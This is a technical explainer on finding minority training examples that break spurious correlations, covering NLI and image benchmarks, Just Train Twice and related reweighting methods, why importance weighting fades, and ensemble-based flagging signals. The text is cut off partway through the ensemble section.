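# Using ensembles of models to find minority training examples and upsample them for robustness

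## What is a minority training example, and how is robustness to it measured?

A classifier learns to label inputs from labeled examples. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, including a *spurious correlation*, or shortcut, which is a pattern that is not part of the task, such as the background of a photograph or a telltale word. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on most examples but fails on the few that break the pattern. One remedy is to train one or more models, find the training examples they get wrong, and show those examples more often when training again. The hope is that many of these examples break a shortcut.

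Much of this research concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right without using who paid whom, because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and such pairs are mostly entailments in the usual training data. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the overlap is just as high but the premise no longer entails the hypothesis, so a model that relies on overlap wrongly answers "entailment".

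### Where the shortcuts come from

Both of the best-known shortcuts in NLI come from how researchers collected the data. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford corpus, SNLI, from photo captions. About 2,500 crowd workers saw captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became hypotheses labeled entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively. SNLI has 570,152 pairs, 550,152 of them for training.

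People hired to write example sentences fall into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) found that workers often made a contradiction by adding a negation, a neutral sentence by adding a purpose, and an entailment by making the caption vaguer. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction says she is not taking money for them, and the neutral sentence says she is selling them to provide for her family. The instructions may have caused some of these habits. Their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

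Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone to measure how much their wording reveals the label. The classifier could not do inference without the premises, but it still got 67% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same kind of clues in NLI data written by language models instead of crowd workers.

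The overlap shortcut has a similar origin, since the quickest way to write an entailed sentence is to delete words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. In MNLI, a later corpus with more varied text, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". These pairs are weaker evidence against the shortcut because a model can handle them with an extra rule about negation and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

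### Minority examples, and other things that models get wrong

A *minority example* is a training example that runs counter to a spurious correlation in the dataset, and a *majority example* is one that fits it. The term *minority example* comes from *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020). The pair in which the judge pays the actor is a minority example for the overlap shortcut, and an entailed pair whose hypothesis contains "never" is a minority example for the negation shortcut.

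An example is in the minority only relative to a particular shortcut and dataset, and is not necessarily flawed. Researchers have some freedom in deciding which examples count. Tu and colleagues found 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise, while McCoy and colleagues found 261, so the two teams evidently counted differently. For another analysis, Tu and colleagues set the threshold at 80% overlap.

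By any of these counts the examples are very rare, since 727 pairs is fewer than two in every thousand of MNLI's training set, but they have a large effect on robustness. Tu and colleagues sorted the non-entailment pairs by overlap, removed increasing numbers of them starting with the highest overlap, and retrained. They then tested the models on HANS, a set of high-overlap pairs that McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. Accuracy fell steadily, and with 6.4% removed most of the pretrained models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. The models had therefore learned what they knew about these cases from a small number of counterexamples, which is the best reason to think that showing the counterexamples more often could help.

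The same experiments suggest how one might find minority examples. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, its accuracy levelled off after about five passes through the data on held-out pairs, but took about ten on the minority pairs. A model gets minority examples wrong for longer, so its errors can help identify them.

A *hard example*, in the broad sense, is one that models tend to get wrong for any reason. Being in the minority is only one such reason.

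Some examples stay difficult even when a model is trained on many like them. Tu and colleagues compared HANS with PAWS, a set of question pairs that share nearly all their words, where the task is to tell whether the two questions mean the same. One pair consists of "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the same question with "poor" and "rich" swapped. A shortcut based on word overlap fails on these pairs too. But when Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS and had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. HANS-like pairs were hard mostly because the original training data held so few of them. PAWS-like pairs are hard even with many training examples, so repeating the few in a training set will probably help less.

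Other examples are ambiguous. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences are about the same boat, and otherwise the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues, who give this example, tried to reduce the ambiguity by tying both sentences to one photo, but some remained. They had five people label each pair in about a tenth of SNLI, and all five agreed on only 58% of those pairs. For one pair, about a woman in costume with an umbrella, three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. A model that gets such a pair wrong may have made a reasonable choice.

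Some examples have the wrong label. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) lists SNLI training pairs for which models almost never predict the given label. In one, the premise puts a skier on the edge of a ramp, the hypothesis is "The skier was on the edge of the ramp", and the label is neutral. The model predicted entailment with 98% confidence, which was counted as an error. Repeating a mislabeled example like this teaches the model a mistake, whereas repeating a minority example teaches it something true about the task. The error alone doesn't show which kind of example it is, and sets of examples selected by their errors do contain wrong labels.

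### Ensembles, teachers and students

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task. The models often share one design and differ only in the random numbers that training started from. They are usually combined by averaging the probabilities they give to each label. Because the models make partly different mistakes, the average tends to be more accurate than a single model, and the pattern of their mistakes can help flag minority examples.

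*Knowledge distillation* trains one model, the *student*, to match the predicted probabilities of another, the *teacher*, often after or alongside ordinary training on the labels. These probabilities contain more information than a label. For example, 60% entailment and 40% neutral indicates that a sentence pair is borderline. The goal is usually a small model that keeps much of the quality of a large one. *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (Stacey and Rei, 2023) distils a BERT model with 110 million parameters into TinyBERT, which has 4.4 million. The teacher can also be an ensemble, and the student then matches the average of its members' probabilities.

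### Tests for language models

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and has the same shortcuts in the same proportions, so a model that relies on the shortcuts scores well. Researchers therefore use *adversarial test sets*, which they build or filter so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers.

SNLI-hard is the simplest of these. Gururangan and colleagues built it from the SNLI test pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (Vu, Greco and colleagues, 2018) reports 3,261 such pairs out of 9,824, split almost evenly among the three labels. Three leading NLI models of the time scored 85–87% on the full test set, 92–93% on the pairs the classifier got right, and 69–73% on SNLI-hard.

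The filter is somewhat imprecise. The classifier can misclassify a pair because the wording points to the wrong label or because it gives no clue, and only the first kind is strictly a minority example. *HypoNLI* (2020) uses a stricter split, whose hard part holds only pairs where the wording points away from the correct label. The filter also misses shortcuts that involve the premise. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) illustrates this with an artificial dataset in which each premise is the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can only guess there, but any model that reads the premise can solve the whole set without inference. A hand check by Vu and colleagues, which covered only 176 hard pairs, found no sign that SNLI-hard has more wrong labels than the test set as a whole. They judged 10% of the contradictions in the hard part to be wrong, against 16% in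 the full test set, and the other two labels also had slightly lower error rates in the hard part.

HANS goes after word overlap and is entirely artificial. McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The templates cover three versions of the shortcut:

- The hypothesis reuses words of the premise in any order, as in the pair about the judge and the actor.
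- The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the 30,000 pairs and the wrong answer for the other half, so a model that always follows it scores 50%. This is also the score expected from chance, since there are only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested came close to always following the shortcut, and most of their scores were below 10% on the half where it fails.

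HANS scores can change with training length and random seed. Tu and colleagues got 62.5% from a BERT model that had scored 53.8% in earlier work, mainly by training it for longer. Across five runs that differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation was 3.4 points on HANS and 0.1 on MNLI, so a gain of two or three points on HANS from a single run is weak evidence of better robustness.

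Small models do badly on HANS. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, compared BERT with DistilBERT, a distilled version with about 60% of the parameters. DistilBERT scored 1.9 points lower than BERT on MNLI, but on HANS it scored 51.2%, close to chance, compared with BERT's 59.8%. Undistilled models of the same size as DistilBERT scored about 52% on HANS, so most of the loss seems to come from the smaller size.

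MNLI can also serve as an *out-of-domain test set*, which tests a model on the same task but with different kinds of text from its training data. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) collected MNLI in much the same way as SNLI but took the premises from ten genres of written and spoken English. Five genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations, appear in both the training and the test data, and tests on these are called "matched". The other five, including fundraising letters and the 9/11 Commission report, appear only in the "mismatched" tests. These names are misleading for a model trained on SNLI, because SNLI's premises are all photo captions, so all ten genres are new to the model and both sets of tests are out-of-domain.

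SNLI-hard and MNLI measure different things. SNLI-hard comes from the same captions and crowd workers as the training data, and only the mix of examples differs. MNLI changes the vocabulary, sentence length and subject matter, but many of the old shortcuts still work because crowd workers wrote its hypotheses under similar instructions. Stacey and Rei trained BERT on SNLI and got 90.6% on the SNLI test set, 80.3% on SNLI-hard and 75.0% on both halves of MNLI. A method that improves accuracy on one of the two harder sets may do little for the other. When they gave a distilled student extra machine-written text in the style of some MNLI genres, its score rose by 2.3 points on mismatched MNLI and by 0.2 on SNLI-hard.

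### Tests for image models

Nobody has recorded which SNLI training examples contradict which shortcut, but image researchers often work with datasets where this is known. The two standard ones go back to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019).

Waterbirds was made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the background predicts the type of bird well even though it isn't part of the bird. In the test set, each type is split evenly between the two backgrounds. For CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut is gender, because most blond people in the images are women. Dark-haired women and men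 are about equally common, at 44% and 41% of the images according to *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023), but blond women make up 14% and blond men 1%.

Each combination of label and shortcut feature is a group, so both datasets have four. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues report it next to the average for models trained in the ordinary way. They also divided MNLI into six groups, by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word:

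| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The average hides the problem because it weights each group by its share of the training data, so the small groups barely affect it. All of these models got at least 99.9% of their training examples right, even in the worst group. They had memorised the minority examples without learning much from them. This makes it hard to use any method that looks for errors on the training set, because a model trained to the end makes almost none.

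Both datasets remain in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tests on both, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a test of a general vision-language model that is told to ignore the background when classifying Waterbirds images. *SpurLens* (2025) reports clear gaps between groups for such models too, but notes that the pasted images may cause errors simply because they look artificial. Some Waterbirds labels are also wrong. *MaskTune* (2022) found landbirds labeled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and provided a corrected version of the dataset. The smallest group has 56 images, so a few errors could matter.

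A method that does best on one of these datasets may do poorly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) tested whether ordinary training fails on some groups in a benchmark, whether the benchmark's scores separate one method from another, and whether benchmarks where the shortcut causes similar trouble rank methods similarly. Waterbirds and CelebA passed all three tests, while MNLI divided into groups failed the third. Even so, scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated with each other, and the best method on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark.

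## How does training twice on one model's mistakes work?

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) stopped training the first of its two models early, because a network trained to the end makes almost no errors on its training data. Later papers usually use JTT as a baseline.

### Just Train Twice

JTT has four steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but only for T passes through the data. This model is the detector.
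2. Run the detector on the same training data. The examples it misclassifies form the flagged set.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each flagged example and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second model on the new set and discard the detector.

The best T and λ differ greatly between datasets. Liu and colleagues chose 60 passes and 100 copies for Waterbirds, one pass and 50 copies for CelebA, and two passes and 6 copies for MNLI. On Waterbirds, any T from 40 to 60 worked well, and results got worse outside that range. Presumably the detector still gets many ordinary examples wrong after a shorter first run, and has begun to memorise the minority examples after a longer one.

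The table gives their results and includes a fourth dataset, CivilComments, which consists of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut there is the mention of a demographic group, such as women or Muslims. Group DRO, in the fourth column, uses the group label of every training example and keeps shifting weight to the group with the highest loss. Its results are a rough ceiling for methods that lack those labels.

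| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, JTT | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

JTT closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO on average, but only about half of it on MNLI. It also lowered average accuracy by 1.5 to 7.6 points. Ordinary training does better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, at least partly because Liu and colleagues tuned it for worst-group accuracy too. Later methods have scored higher.

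The flagged set is a less precise selection than one might expect. On Waterbirds it contains about 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but they make up only 19% of it. The reported rates imply a flagged set of about 260 images, and from that one can work out what the second model sees:

| Group in Waterbirds | Share of training set | Share of flagged set | Share after making 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
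| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% | 48% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% | 16% |

More than half of the flagged images are waterbirds on water, which are majority examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detector misclassifies them because waterbirds are rare overall, at 23% of the training set. Flagging these images still helps, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% without them in the flagged set. But replacing every flagged image with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86%. So on Waterbirds, JTT seems to work mainly by changing the proportions of the groups, and it matters little which images from a group it repeats.

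Keeping the flagged set fixed also helps. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% in a variant that re-flagged examples every 10 passes, based on the second model's current errors, and 88.6% when it re-flagged them every 50 passes.

### Learning from Failure and forgettable examples

JTT requires choosing a good time to stop training the detector. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) had avoided this requirement in *Learning from Failure* by training two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased.

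The starting point was an experiment on colored handwritten digits, in which each digit had its own color in nearly all training images. Networks trained to name the digit got only 50% right on test images where color and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% after training on unbiased data. Networks trained to name the color got almost everything right, even though digit and color predicted each other equally well in training. A shortcut did harm only when it was easier to learn than the task. In the harmful case, the loss on majority examples quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on minority examples rose at first and fell only later.

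The biased network exaggerates this early behavior. Its loss on an example is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network gives to the true label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss, which determines how strongly the example changes the network, is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its ordinary influence, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. The network therefore learns mostly from examples it already gets right, which tend to fit the shortcut.

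The other network trains on the same batches with an ordinary loss, but each example gets the weight

$$W = \frac{L_{\text{biased}}}{L_{\text{biased}} + L_{\text{other}}}$$

where the two L's are the current losses of the two networks on that example. Suppose the second network gives the true label a probability of 0.5, a loss of 0.69. If the biased network gives it 0.1, its loss is 2.30 and the weight is 0.77. If the biased network gives it 0.9, its loss is 0.11 and the weight is 0.13. The weights change throughout training, whereas JTT flags once and treats all flagged examples alike.

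When 99.5% of the colored digits were majority examples, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35% to 63%. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, however, it had lower worst-group accuracy than JTT on all four datasets, scoring 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.8% on CivilComments.

In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) tracked a detector's mistakes throughout training instead of checking them at one point. They call an example forgettable if the detector never learns it, or classifies it correctly and later gets it wrong. Their detectors were small models, one of which represented each sentence only as a bag of words, ignoring word order. After five passes through MNLI, the bag-of-words detector had flagged 63,390 of 392,703 training pairs (16%) as forgettable.

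The negation shortcut is absent from this flagged set. In MNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions have a word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis, compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the flagged pairs, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%.

The second round also differs from JTT's. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT for three passes over all of MNLI, then trained the same model for three more passes over only the flagged pairs, at a lower learning rate. Accuracy on HANS, the test set for word overlap, rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. Continuing on the same number of random pairs gave 63.6% on HANS, so extra training alone explains very little of the gain. A model trained only on forgettable examples from the start did poorly, so the first round is necessary.

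### From a goal to a sampling probability

JTT finds the number of copies by trial and error. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, derived a weight for each example from an explicit goal. They want a model that does about equally well on majority and minority examples, so they minimise whichever of the two average losses is larger:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{b} \; \frac{1}{n_b} \sum_{i \in G_b} \ell_i(\theta)$$

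Here θ is the model's parameters, G_b is the set of either majority or minority examples, n_b is the number of examples in G_b, and ℓ_i is the loss on example i.

Now assume that the minority examples have the larger average loss. The maximum is then simply the average loss over the minority examples. One can write it as a sum over the whole training set by giving each example a marker m_i, which is 1 for a minority example and 0 for a majority example:

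$$\sum_{i} \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j} \, \ell_i(\theta)$$

Nobody knows the markers. Han and colleagues therefore train a biased model with the same loss as in Learning from Failure, and use its disagreement with the label as a stand-in. If the biased model gives the true label of example i the probability p_i, it disagrees with the label with probability 1 − p_i. Putting this in place of m_i gives the weight

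$$r_i = \frac{1 - p_i}{\sum_j (1 - p_j)}$$

The weights add up to one, so disagreement-probability resampling (DPR) can use them as the probabilities of drawing each training example.

Here is a made-up training set of four images, with JTT for comparison. JTT uses the same biased model to flag images, then makes six copies of each flagged image.

| Image | p | 1 − p | Share of draws, DPR | Share of draws, JTT |
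|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 0.85 | 0.15 | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Landbird on water | 0.60 | 0.40 | 26.7% | 11.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 0.10 | 0.90 | 60.0% | 66.7% |

The values of 1 − p add up to 1.50, so the waterbird on land gets 0.90/1.50 = 60% of the draws. The two methods differ most on the landbird on water. The biased model classifies it correctly by a small margin, so JTT doesn't flag it and shows it less often than the 25% it would get in ordinary training, while DPR shows it slightly more often.

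The minority examples' share of the draws depends on how confident the biased model is, even on examples it gets right. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on 95 majority examples and 0.10 on 5 minority examples, the minority examples get 49% of the draws. If the probability on the majority examples were 0.99 instead, that share would be 83%, even though the model's predicted labels would be the same. DPR therefore has a temperature setting that makes the biased model's probabilities more or less extreme, and the best value differed between datasets.

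The derivation also assumes that the loss is higher on minority examples than on majority examples. A freshly initialised network has about the same loss on both, so Han and colleagues start the second model from the parameters of the biased one. On colored digits with 0.5% minority examples, accuracy was 97.5% with this start and 66.5% without it. Training could still bring the minority loss below the majority loss. The original objective would then put the weight on the majority examples, but the sampling probabilities would stay the same.

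DPR reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 81.5% for JTT. Its lead was larger when classifying face photographs as young or old, where only 0.5% of the training images went against a link between age and gender. DPR's accuracy on minority test images there was 76.8%, compared with 56.1% for JTT and 55.9% for ordinary training. Without random crops, rotations and color changes, that accuracy fell to 63.4%, which suggests that repeating a few images works much better if they vary a little each time. On CivilComments, DPR's worst-group accuracy was only 1.6 points higher than JTT's, while its average accuracy was much lower, at 82.9% compared with 91.1%.

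### When the shortcut does not come first

All these methods assume that a network learns the shortcut before it learns the task. The loss curves for the colored digits and BERT's slower progress on minority pairs in MNLI are good evidence that it often does. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a simple two-layer network. Early in training, a shortcut feature's influence on the network's output grows with the feature's strength and with how much more often it occurs in one class than in the other. If the feature is strong and the majority is much larger than the minority, the network's outputs separate majority from minority examples within the first few passes.

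But these conditions don't always hold. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) tracked each group's accuracy during ordinary training on the four datasets that Liu and colleagues had used. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, so an early model does better on the worst group than the finished one. The early model's errors therefore may not reliably show which examples the finished model will get wrong.

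SELF runs an early model and the final model on held-out data and picks the 20 to 500 examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. These examples are then labeled and used to adjust only the last layer of the final model. The method works regardless of which model relies more on the shortcut.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of a real feature with strength 1 and a shortcut feature with strength 0.8. The two models differ only in that one puts 0.3 more weight on the real feature and 0.3 less on the shortcut. In a majority example, both features point to the same label, so the models' scores differ by 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06. In a minority example, the features point to opposite labels, so the scores differ by 0.3 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.54. These differences are the same size if the weight moves the other way.

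LaBonte and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the examples for this last step. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Examples chosen by | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Errors of the early model | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Disagreement between early and final model | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

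Choosing examples by errors did badly on CivilComments, as expected from the falling accuracy. Choosing by disagreement avoided that failure but did no better on CivilComments than choosing at random. On MNLI, choosing by the early model's errors worked best. The comparison is also limited evidence about JTT itself, which retrains the whole network. With only the last layer free to change, the model learned about 1% of the CivilComments examples chosen by errors.

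JTT did raise worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, but perhaps for a different reason. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in its flagged set as in the training data, whichever demographic group they mentioned, and non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common. Since about 11% of all comments are toxic, the flagged set must have been almost entirely toxic comments. JTT was in effect balancing the two labels, and Liu and colleagues note that plain label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. SELF also balances the labels, which probably explains why random selection does so well there.

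### Why extra weight can wear off

Even when the detector flags the right examples, giving them more weight may not change the final model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the effect was gone, and networks with different weights agreed about as much as networks with different random seeds. The effect also faded when they trained BERT on pairs of sentences, but only after more than 100 passes, and people usually train BERT for three or four. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments with consistent results.

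The effect of the extra weight fades as the network's scores grow. When a network gets an example right, its loss on that example is roughly e^(−z), where z is the gap between the score of the correct label and that of its rival. Multiplying the loss by 100 gives e^(−(z − 4.6)), because the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the extra weight has the same effect as making the gap 4.6 smaller. That is a large change when the gaps are around 5. But once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores. When the gaps reach 500, a difference of 4.6 has little effect, and the boundary between the classes depends only on where the examples lie. Upsampling has the same problem, because a hundred copies of an image lie in the same place as one.

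*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result that also covers weights that change during training. The proof starts with a linear model that has more parameters than training examples and is trained with a squared loss. Each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, these updates can reach only one set of parameters that fits all the labels, so any training that fits them all must end there, whatever the weights. The proof extends to very wide neural networks, where the weighted and unweighted models end up nearly the same. For linear models on separable data, *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that weights do affect how fast training converges.

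Upweighting examples can still work if the network is kept from fitting all the training data, either by stopping early or by regularisation, most often an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters. Zhai and colleagues show that the penalty must be strong enough to lower training accuracy noticeably. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty preserved some of the effect of the example weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

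Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed a strong L2 penalty or early stopping to beat ordinary training on CelebA. When trained to the end with the usual penalty, both methods scored 41.1% in the worst group. Group DRO scored 86.7% with a penalty a thousand times larger, and 88.3% with early stopping. The larger penalty didn't help ordinary training, which scored 37.8% with it. MNLI showed a similar pattern, except that only early stopping worked there. Waterbirds was a partial exception, because group DRO scored 76.9% even without extra regularisation, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training.

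JTT's results also depend on strong regularization. For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues chose an L2 penalty 10,000 times the usual size. Anyone who copies the upsampling but trains a large network to the end with default settings may see little benefit.

Removing examples, unlike reweighting them, changes which points the network has to fit. Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of a class shifted the predictions, and that upweighting the remaining examples did not undo the shift. The method of applying weights may also matter in training runs of ordinary length. Han and colleagues got 97.5% accuracy on colored digits when they sampled examples in proportion to their weights, and 95.0% when they multiplied the losses by the weights.

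### Tuning without group labels

JTT needs no group labels for its training data, but it needs them to choose T, λ and the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples for comparing settings. They knew the group of every example in that set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both are below what ordinary training achieves with well-chosen settings. Learning from Failure did worse, at 44.1% and 24.4%.

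Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, explain why average validation accuracy is a poor guide for selecting models. Relying on shortcuts usually raises a model's accuracy on the validation set, as it does on an ordinary test set. And when a network begins to give up a shortcut, its accuracy on majority examples dips for a while, so someone watching the average would stop training at that point. To measure the harm, the researchers divide the best worst-group accuracy a method could reach by the worst-group accuracy it reaches when models are selected by average accuracy. From the scores above, this ratio is about 1.4 for JTT on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA.

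A small number of group labels may be enough for tuning. On Waterbirds, JTT did as well as before with 119 validation images, a tenth of the full set, but its worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0% with half as many. That smallest set would contain only about seven waterbirds on land, so one lucky guess could decide which of two settings is chosen. LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF still performs well with group labels for just 1% of the validation data, which is six images on Waterbirds. However, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) finds that with little data, choosing by worst-group loss can produce a higher worst-group loss than choosing by overall loss, because the estimate is so noisy. When there are many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends averaging over the few worst groups instead of using only the worst one.

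Several methods use no group labels at all. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues record each training example's loss after every pass and split each class into two clusters by loss history. They then upsample the smaller cluster until it matches the larger one, so there is no T or λ to choose. Yang and colleagues cluster the network's outputs early in training and sample more from the smaller clusters. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) keeps the validation step but infers artificial groups for it that differ in how well the shortcut holds.

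LaBonte and colleagues used an even simpler method. They trained on 95% of the data and then retrained the last layer on the remaining 5%, with the classes balanced and all settings fixed in advance. Compared with class-balanced training on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets, by up to 17 points, and lowered it on the fourth, MNLI. They could not explain why it works, since the held-out 5% has the same small share of minority examples as the rest.

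Group labels are still commonly used for tuning. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses worst-group loss on validation data to guide training, and the comparison tables in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) have a separate mark for methods that use group labels only for tuning and early stopping. So a method described as working "without group labels" may still need someone who knows the shortcut to label some examples for it.

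## How do several models flag examples that one model misses?

A single detector flags the training examples it misclassifies. Another detector trained with a different random seed would flag a somewhat different set. An ensemble gives several predictions for each example, and there is more than one way to use them to decide which examples to flag.

### Four signals

Suppose the ensemble has M members. Let e_im be 1 if member m misclassifies example i, and 0 otherwise. Let p_im be the probabilities that member m assigns to the possible labels for example i, and let ℓ_im be the member's loss on that example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true label.

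The *any-error rule* flags an example if at least one member misclassifies it:

$$\max_m e_{im} = 1$$

The *vote-share rule* uses the fraction of members that misclassify the example:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} e_{im}$$

One can flag examples whose vote share is above a threshold, or give more weight to examples with higher shares. The any-error rule uses the lowest possible threshold.

*Loss variance* measures how much the members' losses differ from their average:

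$$V_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} \left(\ell_{im} - \bar{\ell}_i\right)^2$$

*Disagreement* compares the members with each other and ignores the label. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, average over all pairs of members:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{M^2} \sum_{m} \sum_{k} \text{JS}(p_{im}, p_{ik})$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical and at most 0.69. A cruder version counts the pairs of ensemble members that predict different labels.

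Here are the four signals for some made-up examples with two possible labels and four members:

| Example | Probability of the true label | Any error? | Vote share | Loss variance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Split | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | Yes | 0.5 | 1.21 | 0.18 |
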